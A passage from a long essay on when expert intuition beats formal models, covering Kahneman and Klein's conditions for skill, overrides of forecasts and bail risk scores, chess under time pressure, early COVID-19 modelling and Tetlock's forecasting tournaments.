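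The study examined how the officers decided and did not assess whether their decisions were correct. The officers gave their accounts from memory, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative when an officer couldn't name one. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for nearly a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. Recognition accounted for only 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 at the other incidents. The crews mostly argued over options in groups and eventually called in consultants.

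### Two conditions

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that they mostly didn't. Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse sees that a baby is seriously ill in much the same way as she sees that a friend is tired. Recognition can be skilled only if two conditions hold:

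1. The environment is regular enough. There must be stable links between things a person can notice and what happens later. Kahneman and Klein call such an environment "high-validity".
2. The person has had the chance to learn those links, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

A situation can be regular enough for skill to develop even when each outcome is uncertain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but the better bets win more often. Fires and sick babies also show patterns that people can learn. Individual share prices lack this regularity, because if public information reliably predicted a rise, traders would already have bought.

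Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

The two conditions explain most of the conflict between the traditions. Meehl's clinicians were predicting distant outcomes from weak clues, and many of them would seldom have learned what happened to their patients. A formula does better there because it can detect weak patterns in a large set of cases and apply them consistently. Klein's side also counts people as experts if they are among the best in their profession, while Kahneman's compares them with the best available formula. An experienced clinician can easily be an expert by Klein's standard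 and still predict less accurately than the formula.

Confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold. An intuition from long practice feels the same as one from a misleading first impression, so people cannot tell which they have. Confidence depends largely on whether the information is consistent, so several weak clues that support the same conclusion can make someone very sure.

Researchers can sometimes turn a good intuition into something more like a simple rule, which others can test. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter went through particular cases with them and listed the signs they had used. Some weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another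 colleague confirmed the list with nurses at a second hospital and used it to train new nurses.

### What Fat Tony has had the chance to learn

Tony's trade in repossessed houses meets both conditions fairly well. He deals with bank employees often, and they probably behave alike because their jobs give them similar reasons to want a quick sale. He learns within days whether a low offer has succeeded, and perhaps within months what a buyer will pay for the house. The resale price is less clear feedback than the bank's answer, because in a rising market almost any house will sell at a profit.

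Experience helps less in judging a government, a war or a new technology, because there are few cases, each differs from the last in important ways, and the result may take years to arrive and still be disputed. Kahneman and Klein class long-term political forecasting as close to a zero-validity environment, citing a long study in which experts did no better than attentive newspaper readers. Tony's thirty years of haggling would not help with such forecasts, except where the answer depends on something he has often seen, such as whether a negotiator is desperate to close a deal.

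Tony probably wouldn't notice when a problem was outside his expertise. Kahneman and Klein describe expertise as "fractionated", meaning that people have real skill at some parts of their job and little at others. In their example, which is close to Tony's speciality, auditors can be expert with hard figures, such as what customers owe, and much weaker with softer evidence, such as signs of fraud. The example comes from a colleague's remark rather than a published study, but it fits with the poor record of experienced professionals at detecting lies. Auditors usually find out whether a customer paid, but they may never find out that a manager deceived them.

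Tony's feedback is also selective, because he learns how a deal turned out only if he made it. Suppose 100 people offer him a deal and 20 of them are crooks. He refuses 90 on instinct, but his instinct is no better than chance, and two of the ten he accepts cheat him. He has turned away 18 crooks, which he may well boast about, and 72 honest sellers, whom he never hears of again. To test his instinct, he would have to compare the proportion of crooks among the people he accepted with the proportion among those he refused. Both are 20% here, but he sees only the first.

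When he trusts a crook, he loses money and becomes more suspicious, but when he refuses an honest seller, nothing happens to make him less so. Experience could therefore make him steadily more suspicious without making him any better at telling crooks from honest sellers.

Survivorship is a further problem, because the people we can ask about their instincts are the ones still in business. If 1,000 dealers have no skill and half of those remaining go bust each year, about 31 will be left after five years, each with an unbroken record and probably a theory to explain it. Nobody interviews the other 969, though many of them may have had the same theory. Kahneman and Klein say that people who succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill, and that finance is a rich source of examples. Taleb made a similar argument about successful traders in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), years before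 he created Fat Tony.

Klein's fire study has a milder form of the same weakness. Every officer had served for at least 12 years, so the study left out anyone who had relied on bad instincts and then quit, lost his command or died. A fairer test of street wisdom would be to follow everyone who started out as a dealer in a given year and record their judgements before the results came in.

### The broken leg

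Even when a formula beats an expert on average, the expert may know something about the current case that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's standard example, a sociologist's equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the equation.

Overriding the equation works here because the broken leg is a plain fact with an obvious effect on the outcome, and is too rare for the equation to have taken it into account. But people see such exceptions more often than they occur. A clinician who feels that a patient is special may be reacting to something the equation already includes, or to something that does not affect the outcome.

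An expert who overrides a formula's yes-or-no forecasts improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden, because each override turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert overrides 20 of the 100 at random. On average, 16 right answers become wrong and four wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. If the expert chooses better, and the formula was wrong in 12 of the 20, accuracy rises to 84%.

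By Bayes' rule, whatever prompts the override must therefore be several times as common when the formula is wrong as when it is right. The minimum ratio is a / (1 − a), where a is the formula's accuracy.

| Accuracy of the formula | How many times more common the warning sign must be when the formula is wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

A broken leg easily passes the test at 90%, since hardly anyone who goes to the cinema has broken a leg that day, but a vague sense that the professor looked tired almost certainly doesn't. The table also shows that experts should override less often as formulas improve, unless their reasons for overriding improve too. The table counts both kinds of error equally, so someone who thinks one error is far worse, such as missing a cancer, could reasonably override on weaker evidence to avoid it.

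### Managers and sales forecasts

Sales forecasting provides plenty of data on overriding formal forecasts, because software often produces a forecast that a manager then adjusts. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts, and the food company adjusted 91%.

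Leaving out the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. That modest gain conceals large differences:

- Large adjustments tended to help. A manager who makes a big change will look foolish if it goes wrong, so he usually has a definite reason, such as a promotion that the software doesn't know about.
- Small adjustments made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that some forecasters were tweaking the numbers just to show that they were doing their job.
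- Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction altogether, for instance raising a forecast of 600 units to 650 when sales turned out to be 580.

If the managers had made only their downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by over 20 points instead of 3.6. The measure exaggerates this difference somewhat, because the same miss produces a larger percentage error when the forecast is too high. Forecasting 100 units and selling 20 counts as an error of 400%, but forecasting 20 and selling 100 counts as only 80%. That can't explain why so many of the upward adjustments went the wrong way. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing, and Fat Tony would also check whose bonus depended on the forecast.

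The retailer's upward adjustments raised its error from 32% to 65%, but its staff were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, which should be higher than the most likely level of sales. They called both numbers "forecasts". An override can therefore look like bad judgement when the person is answering a different question from the one the formula was built for, as Tony was with the coin.

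In a later study, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments again did better than upward ones. The main reason for having forecasters make adjustments is that they may have information the software lacks, but the study found only weak evidence that they used such information well. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

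*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a spare-parts chain in which letting merchants override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The experiment also confirmed that a more accurate forecast is not always more profitable, so studies that measure only accuracy may undervalue some overrides.

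### Judges and risk scores

Bail judges in many American courts see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. They can ignore it, and often do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used records from a large mid-Atlantic city to measure whether judges were right to ignore the score.

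The researchers faced Tony's problem of selective feedback. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have behaved well outside. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people, and lenient judges released many defendants whom stricter ones would have detained. The researchers could use the differences between judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same proportion of defendants. Tony could make a similar check by asking a more trusting dealer who sees similar sellers how often they cheat him.

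When the judges overrode the score, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which is probably the closest judges come to Tony's street education. Perhaps police work also gives selective feedback, since officers tend to meet the people who reoffend. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, notes that the sample had only 62 judges. The successful group was therefore about six people, too few to support much of a theory about their backgrounds.

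In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider. The worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to overreact to a vivid event. After hearing a case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

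By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a randomised trial of a similar risk score, reports that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made decisions less accurate. Both results can be true because Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which tests only how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk. An algorithm that replaces the judge also determines how many people are detained, and it can rank defendants well but still detain far too many people or too few.

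Judges may follow or ignore a score for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The economist Alex Albright studied bail cases in which some decisions came with an algorithm's recommendation and others didn't. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. One explanation is that judges who release someone on the algorithm's advice can put some of the blame on it if the release goes wrong.

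### Overriding AI

People sometimes follow AI advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed ten datasets in which people first made a decision and then saw an AI's view. In 21% of cases the person was wrong and the AI was right, but people changed their minds in only 34% of those cases, so they kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one in about 14% of all cases. It worked better to have the person and the AI judge each case separately and, if they disagreed, to have a second person who had not seen the AI's answer decide between them.

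Radiologists have a related difficulty in combining an AI's predictions with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both may be based on the same shadow on a scan.

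In medicine more generally, adding a person to check an AI's work lowered performance when the AI alone outperformed people, according to Medical Economics. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, adds that the most expert people are the most reluctant to accept algorithmic advice. They may have good reason to trust their own judgement over a novice's, but that is weak evidence that they should trust it over an algorithm's.

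People and AI can still do better together than either does alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with the help of two AI systems. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with just over a third for the people alone and about three-quarters for whichever AI on the team was better on each question. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' answers. Most of the benefit came from people replacing a wrong guess with a correct suggestion.

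Other experiments show people trusting an AI too much. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, presented physicians with a fictitious treatment and an AI that wrongly sorted patients into those who would respond more and those who would respond less. The physicians kept trusting the AI even though the results they saw showed no difference between the groups. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect, and the physicians didn't notice.

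Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians did much better. An AI suggested diagnoses and explained them fluently. When it was wrong, its explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. The two conditions for reliable intuition plausibly explain the difference, since the physicians had years of practice at diagnosis, whereas nobody had experience with the invented treatment. Learning when to overrule an AI also takes practice with a system that stays the same. A doctor who has learned which scans the software misreads may have to relearn this after an update.

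## What changes when there is little time to decide?

Fat Tony complained that the Dr. Johns he met in banking thought too slowly. How much harm slow thinking does depends on why time is short. A chess player may have only seconds to choose a move. An analyst with a forecast due on Friday has no time to build an elaborate model, but plenty of time to think carefully. A health minister can take as long as she likes to study a new epidemic, but it will grow in the meantime. Evidence that snap choices work in chess is therefore little help to the minister.

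### When the clock stops a calculation halfway

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, simulated what happens when a decision method runs out of time. They published a journal version in 1988. Their program chose between options, such as flats to rent, that had scores on several features. It counted every small step, such as reading a score, multiplying or comparing, and a time limit was a cap on the number of steps. Four of their ten methods matter most here:

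- Weighing everything means multiplying each score by the importance of the feature, adding up the results for each flat and picking the highest total.
- Equal weighting means adding up the scores without multiplying.
- The one-reason rule picks the flat that scores best on the most important feature and uses another feature only to break a tie. It is a close relative of take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced.
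- Elimination drops every flat that falls below a minimum on the most important feature, then on the next, until one is left.

In the table, 1 means choosing as well as someone who weighs everything with no time limit, and 0 means choosing no better than at random.

| Method | Average steps needed | Features similar in importance, no limit | Same, 50 steps | Features unequal in importance, no limit | Same, 50 steps |
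|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing everything | 160 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal weighting | 85 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| One-reason rule | 60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination | 87 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

With eight flats and eight features, weighing every feature of every flat takes about 400 steps, or 50 per flat. If the program is capped at 50 steps, it can assess only about one flat, so it picks that one. The one-reason rule needs about 170 steps, so it can't finish this problem under the cap either, but it can finish many of the smaller ones. Payne and colleagues conclude that when time is very short, it is better to look briefly at every option than to study a few.

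Time pressure has to be severe to hurt the method that weighs everything, though. With a cap of 100 steps, that method still scored 0.80 whether or not the features were similar in importance. The one-reason rule scored 0.69 when they were similar and 0.90 when they were not.

The simulation also defines the correct choice as the one reached by weighing everything, and it supplies the right weights. A simpler method could therefore win only if time ran out before the full weighing was finished. The simulation leaves out the advantage that simple rules had with portfolios and flu, where they had little or nothing to estimate.

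People adapt to time pressure much as they should according to the simulation. In one of Payne and colleagues' experiments, volunteers chose between four gambles, taking about 50 seconds on average without a time limit. With a limit of 15 seconds, they looked at fewer than half as many facts and concentrated on the most important ones. In the first half of the session, their accuracy was 0.33 with the limit and 0.63 without it. In the second half, it was 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it, so after a little practice the limit no longer reduced accuracy. However, the volunteers were told the odds, and few real decisions are repeated in such similar form.

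Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage ran three similar experiments for *Inferences under time pressure* (2008). A one-reason rule best predicted people's choices when they had very little time, and a method that weighs all the information predicted best when they had more. These results don't show whether people chose well. In *When time is money*, the payoff shrank as people deliberated. The one-reason rule did very well in simulations of this task, but people who were asked to aim for accuracy earned less than those who were asked to save effort. They seem to have kept thinking after it stopped increasing their earnings.

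### Does a chess expert's first move improve with thought?

Klein's fire commanders usually acted on the first workable option that came to mind, and nobody could check whether a better one existed. Computers can now grade every chess move, so researchers can check whether a chess player had a better move than the first one that came to mind.

Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, describe an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which chess players thought aloud for up to five minutes about a position. Both stronger and weaker players finally chose moves that were, on average, better than the first ones they mentioned. The stronger players kept their first move 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in hard ones. Even that first move was hardly a snap judgement, since players in such experiments typically take a couple of minutes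 to orient themselves before they propose anything, according to *Intuition in chess*.

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) gave 34 chess players 15 seconds to pick a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives, and then four minutes to reconsider. The extra time improved the weaker players' choices but not the masters'. This is the best chess evidence for quick judgement like Tony's, but it comes from ten masters and four positions, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

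Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 92 chess players, mostly below master level, in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. The players' first ideas were not clearly better than their later ones. The abstract describes their intuitive choices as no worse than their deliberate ones, but the average expert rating was 2.32 for moves made in a hurry and 2.93 for moves made with more time.

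In real games, even grandmasters play worse when they hurry. Vidulich and Tsang compared 20 of them in slow games, at about three minutes per move, and in blitz games against the same opponents, at about 7.5 seconds per move. A computer measured how much worse each move was than the best one available, in pawns. The average rose from 0.20 pawns per move in the slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. Players who lost slow games averaged 0.39 in them, so a typical grandmaster in blitz played about as badly as one who lost a slow game.

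When Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, he had less time for each move, and his performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646. Researchers first took such a small drop to mean that he relied mostly on recognising patterns. Critics answered that it would have moved him from first in the world to about 60th. By the standard rating formula, Kasparov with his usual time would score about 65% in a match against himself in a hurry. Even in a hurry, though, he would still beat almost everybody else, however long they thought. Experience gave him most of his strength, but deliberation added enough to matter a great deal among the best players.

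*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) appears to contradict this. In more than 215,000 moves by professional chess players, the longer a player spent on a move, the less likely it was to be the best one. In slow games, the likelihood fell by about two percentage points with each extra minute. But players think longest about the positions they find hardest, where they are also more likely to err. Sunde and colleagues controlled for several measures of difficulty, but a computer's measure may not capture what a person finds hard. They also found that players with more time left on the clock chose better moves, as one would expect if thinking helps.

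An employer who noticed that his quickest decisions were his best could make the same mistake. He may have decided quickly because the answers were obvious, in which case rushing difficult decisions would make them worse.

### Minutes or days for a forecast

Forecasters of world events seldom need an answer within seconds. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported on 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts in a two-year tournament, spending an average of 3.6 minutes on each. Those who took longer tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.30, as did those who updated their forecasts more often, with a correlation of 0.49. Time spent is therefore associated with 9% of the variation in accuracy and updating with 24% (the squares of the correlations).

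Neither figure shows how much a given person would gain by working longer. Forecasters who spend more time may also be keener or know more to begin with, and those who update often can use news that came out after their first forecast. A better test would give the same people a few minutes for some randomly chosen questions and several days for others. The chess experiments come closer to this, but a chess position contains everything a player needs, while a forecaster can use extra time to look for new facts.

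The tournament results don't fully support either Tony's quick judgement or Dr. John's formal modelling. Hasty forecasters did worse, but the "slow" ones took only minutes, far less than the months a research team might spend on a model. An analyst whose report is due on Friday might do best to make a rough forecast on Monday and revise it every day.

### January 2020

A new epidemic is harder, because waiting for better information has a cost of its own. On 23 January 2020, when a new coronavirus had caused just over 500 confirmed cases, Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) advised that concern was warranted but panic was not. Three days later Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020), in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, urged governments to restrict people's movements early, while little was known about the virus. Their case did not depend on a forecast of deaths:

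1. People travel far more than they used to, so past outbreaks are a poor guide to how fast a new one will spread.
2. Early estimates of how many people each patient infects tend to be too low. A few "superspreaders" cause many of the infections, and a small sample will often miss them.
3. Other unknowns could defeat milder measures. If people without symptoms can pass on the virus, for example, checking temperatures at airports will not stop it.
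4. Cutting contact between people slows the spread whatever the true numbers are.

This was a reasoned argument rather than a gut feeling, and it was almost a simple rule, but it had no trigger, such as a number of cases or a death rate. In early February, Kuppalli and a co-author listed earlier threats, including SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika. Closing borders for every one of them would have caused several expensive false alarms.

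Norman and colleagues would restrict movement anyway, because they think that failing to do so "will eventually cost everything", if not in this outbreak then in a later one. Repeated risks do add up. If each outbreak had a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, the chance that at least one of 100 outbreaks would do so is 9.5%. But the note doesn't estimate the chance for each outbreak, and better vaccines could reduce it over time.

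The note also claims that nearly all the uncertainty points towards a worse outcome. It says early estimates of the death rate are too low because some patients who will die have not died yet. But early counts also miss people with mild infections, which makes the estimates too high, and in January nobody could tell which error was larger.

### What the models said, and when

Formal modelling was also fast. On 17 January, nine days before the note, a team at Imperial College London estimated that Wuhan had about 1,700 cases, when the official count was 41. Their simple model started from three infected travellers from Wuhan who had been found abroad. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from the city's airport, which served some 19 million, and an infection took about ten days to be detected. In ten days, 33,000 of the 19 million would fly out, or about one in 576. Three cases abroad therefore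 implied about 3 × 576, or 1,700, in Wuhan. The uncertainty was wide, from about 400 to 4,500, but even the low end was about ten times the official figure. Tony might have admired the method because it did not depend on numbers from officials with a motive to play the outbreak down.

By 25 January the same team estimated that each patient was infecting 2.6 others. An epidemic shrinks only if each patient infects fewer than one other person, so control measures would have to prevent more than 1 − 1/2.6, or about 62%, of infections. On 27 January Gabriel Leung, who led a modelling group in Hong Kong, called for drastic limits on people's movements. A general argument about uncertainty and an explicit model had led to much the same advice within two days of each other.

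Models that predicted the number of deaths did much worse. In late March the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, at the University of Washington, forecast about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, and in early April it lowered the figure to about 60,000 by August. The country passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 by August. The model assumed that deaths would fall about as quickly as they had risen, as happened in Wuhan. On some days, the next day's deaths fell outside its 95% range in as many as 70% of states, instead of the expected 5% or so.

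Other forecasts were far too high. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month if the state of Georgia reopened. Georgia reopened, and 896 people died. In its best-known forecast, on 16 March, Imperial predicted 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. People did act, so nobody can check that forecast against the actual death toll. It was meant to help governments compare policies.

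Travel restrictions also had mixed results. They delayed the virus's spread, and the outcome depended on how a country used the extra time. Researchers later estimated that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, though it cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. The United States barred most foreign travellers from China on 31 January, within a week of the note, but the virus also reached New York from Europe. New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone in March, suppressed the virus at home, and had fewer than 30 deaths from it that year.

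### What two more weeks of modelling cost

If an epidemic doubles every d days, then t days of waiting multiply it by 2^(t/d).

| Doubling time | Growth in 14 days |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 25 times |
| 5 days | 7 times |
| 6.4 days | 4.6 times |
| 14 days | 2 times |

Confirmed cases rose 48-fold in about 13 days, from just over 500 on 23 January to the 24,000 that Kuppalli reported, doubling every 2.3 days. But doctors were testing many more people, so the virus was spreading more slowly than confirmed cases were rising. Leung's group put the doubling time in Wuhan at 6.4 days. Even at that rate, a government that spent two weeks improving its model would then face nearly five times as many infections.

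If the measures make infections shrink, the delay also multiplies the later harm. A country that starts with seven times as many infections will have about seven times as many on every day of the decline, assuming they shrink at the same rate no matter when it acts. But if the measures only slow the spread and most people catch the virus anyway, acting two weeks earlier mainly postpones the harm, which is still useful if hospitals need time to prepare.

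Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told a parliamentary committee in June 2020 that infections in Britain had been doubling every three to four days before the lockdown of 23 March, and that acting a week earlier would have reduced the final death toll by at least half. A week at that rate is about two doublings, which would suggest a reduction of about three-quarters. The actual reduction could have been smaller than either figure, because many people were already staying at home before the government told them to. Ferguson's team had assumed a doubling time of five days early in the epidemic in its 16 March report. Better data would have helped, mainly by showing that infections were growing faster than assumed and that there was less time to collect data before acting.

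### Ioannidis and the case against acting on bad data

In March, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2020) warned in *Coronavirus disease 2019* that exaggerated claims were driving policy. By one measure of online attention, the most discussed scientific paper of the previous eight years was a preprint, withdrawn within days, that claimed an "uncanny similarity" between the new virus and HIV. The first published report that someone without symptoms had passed on the virus was also wrong, because the woman it described did have symptoms.

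That second example is evidence against his view. Doctors soon established that people without symptoms did spread the virus, so a government that dismissed the idea along with the faulty report would have made a serious mistake. In January, Norman and colleagues had treated symptomless spread as an open question and wanted measures that would work whether or not it occurred.

Ioannidis made a fuller case on 17 March in an essay for the medical news site STAT. He argued that nobody could tell how deadly the virus was without knowing how many people had caught it, and that long lockdowns could themselves do great harm. He wanted governments to test random samples of the population. Using data from an outbreak on a cruise ship, he estimated that between 0.05% and 1% of infected people would die. At a rate of 0.3%, about 10,000 Americans would die if 1% of the population caught the virus.

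The United States passed 10,000 deaths less than three weeks later. Ioannidis had offered the figure as an illustration, and the same essay mentioned a worst case of 40 million deaths worldwide. His death rate of 0.3% was rather low but not absurd. He was much further off on the number of people infected, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated at about 83 million by the end of 2020. At 0.3%, that many infections would mean about 250,000 deaths, compared with roughly 350,000 recorded. He had focused on the death rate, which a random sample could help to measure. But the toll depended even more on how far the virus would spread, and no sample taken in March could have established that.

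Taleb and Bar-Yam replied in a recorded conversation, which *ERRORS 101* summarises. They argued that when the whole system is at risk, people should be willing to decide without reliable data, as they would if a truck were heading towards them. They also argued that acting earlier would have cost far less. Taleb later added that when the death toll has a fat tail, a single forecast of it is a poor guide to action, even if the forecast turns out to be right.

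The truck comparison suits the first few weeks better than the months that followed, when governments had time to learn which measures worked. Unlike stepping out of the road, closing schools for a year does children serious harm. Ioannidis's random tests would have taken weeks and cost little compared with a lockdown. Governments could have imposed restrictions and begun testing on the same day, then used the results to decide which restrictions to lift.

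### Who was really early?

Some members of LessWrong, the rationalist forum, have said their community saw the pandemic coming well before everyone else. A critic who searched the forum found no truly urgent warning there until 28 February. By then, shops in several North American cities had sold out of masks, and the United States had declared a public health emergency. In a poll taken on 24–26 January, 37% of Americans already said they were very concerned.

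Defenders answered that some people in and around the community had raised the alarm in January and were unusually willing to act on a small chance of disaster. One member made a 700% profit by betting that the virus would be a serious problem. That profit is better evidence than people's memories of what they predicted, but one winner may just have been lucky. Universa, the fund run by Taleb's colleague Mark Spitznagel, also made huge gains when markets crashed in March. But it always holds insurance against a crash, so its gains do not show that anyone there foresaw this one.

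People who worry about everything will also be early to worry about a real threat. Many people in the January poll were worried about Ebola and Zika as well, though fewer than were worried about the new virus. Bar-Yam had written about pandemics and extinction in 2016, so he would have been early whichever virus came next. As with Markopolos's suspicions, we also have to count the earlier alarms that came to nothing. The Imperial estimate of 17 January deserves more credit because it was specific and public, and could be checked within weeks.

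### When more analysis pays

According to the classical standard that Todd (2005), in *How much information do we need?*, describes, people should go on considering their options until the cost of doing so outweighs the likely benefit. As a simple rule, do more analysis if

chance that it changes the decision × gain if it does > cost of delay

where the cost of delay includes the price of the analysis itself. If no result would change your mind, the left side is zero, and the study is a waste of time however good it is.

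A woman is about to buy a house and could first pay $500 for a survey. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it will reveal a fault bad enough to make her withdraw, which would save her $40,000, so the survey is worth $4,000 on average. It takes a week, with a 5% chance that someone else buys the house in the meantime, which would cost her $10,000, or $500 on average. The survey and the delay together cost $1,000 on average, which is less than $4,000, so she should wait for the survey.

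Suppose a city faces an outbreak that has a 20% chance of being serious. Closing public places would cost $50 million. If the outbreak is serious, closing now would still leave $100 million of further damage. Waiting two weeks would make that damage seven times as large, or $700 million, because the outbreak doubles every five days. Two weeks of study would show whether the outbreak is serious. Waiting therefore has an 80% chance of avoiding a needless closure, an expected saving of 0.8 × $50 million = $40 million. But it also adds expected damage of 0.2 × $600 million = $120 million, so the city should close public places now, even though the outbreak will probably turn out not to be serious.

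If the outbreak doubled only every two weeks, the delay would cost 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million, and the city should wait for the study. It should also wait if the outbreak doubled every five days but had less than about an 8% chance of being serious. The January note did not include thresholds like these.

Nobody knows these numbers exactly, and working them out also takes time, but people often manage without doing so. Todd mentions a study in which people choosing a flat looked at only 6 of the 25 facts available, and *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that players spend longer on moves where extra thought is more valuable. But chess players can learn when to stop thinking over thousands of games, while a health minister may face one pandemic in her career. She would do better to write down rough numbers for the rule and check whether any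 plausible change to them would reverse the answer.

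## What have forecasting tournaments shown about judgement and models?

The health minister's rough numbers would be forecasts, and one pandemic can't show whether she forecasts well. Forecasting tournaments provide more cases. Everyone gives probabilities for the same future events, and the organisers score every answer once they know the outcomes. So forecasters can't leave out their mistakes, as Tony can when he talks about the crooks he turned away.

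### Foxes and hedgehogs

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how much respected experts disagreed about the cold war. He started collecting predictions that were specific enough to check, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) summarises the study. About 280 people whose work involved some forecasting, such as economists, journalists and intelligence analysts, made around 28,000 predictions. A typical question asked whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same.

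Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing, with a simple rule that always predicted more of the same, and with formal statistical models. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the rule, and the statistical models beat everyone.

The experts' politics, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, after an old Greek line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. The hedgehogs applied the same theory to many subjects and often called events certain or impossible. The foxes drew on many ideas and sources, and often said "maybe". The hedgehogs were less accurate than the chimpanzee's random guesses, while the foxes were more accurate and sometimes also beat the extrapolation rule.

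Overconfidence alone can make a knowledgeable forecaster score worse than someone who gives every outcome equal odds. Suppose a hedgehog answers 100 yes-or-no questions with complete certainty and gets 60 right. His Brier score is 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% every time. If he had given each of his answers a 60% chance of being right, he would have scored 0.24.

Hedgehogs also kept their analysis simple and ignored what they saw as distractions, which sounds like take-the-best. But they applied their theories to every subject, and nobody had tested those theories on new cases the way researchers had tested take-the-best.

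The study doesn't settle the question in favour of models, either. Gardner and Tetlock add that even sophisticated models "work well until they don't", and mention Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners that nearly went bankrupt in 1998. The experts also worked alone, and few had practice making scored forecasts.

### How the intelligence tournament was won

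Tetlock's next project gave forecasters that practice. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Five research teams competed at first. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of working.

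By the account in *Superforecasting* (2015), which Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner, four things helped:

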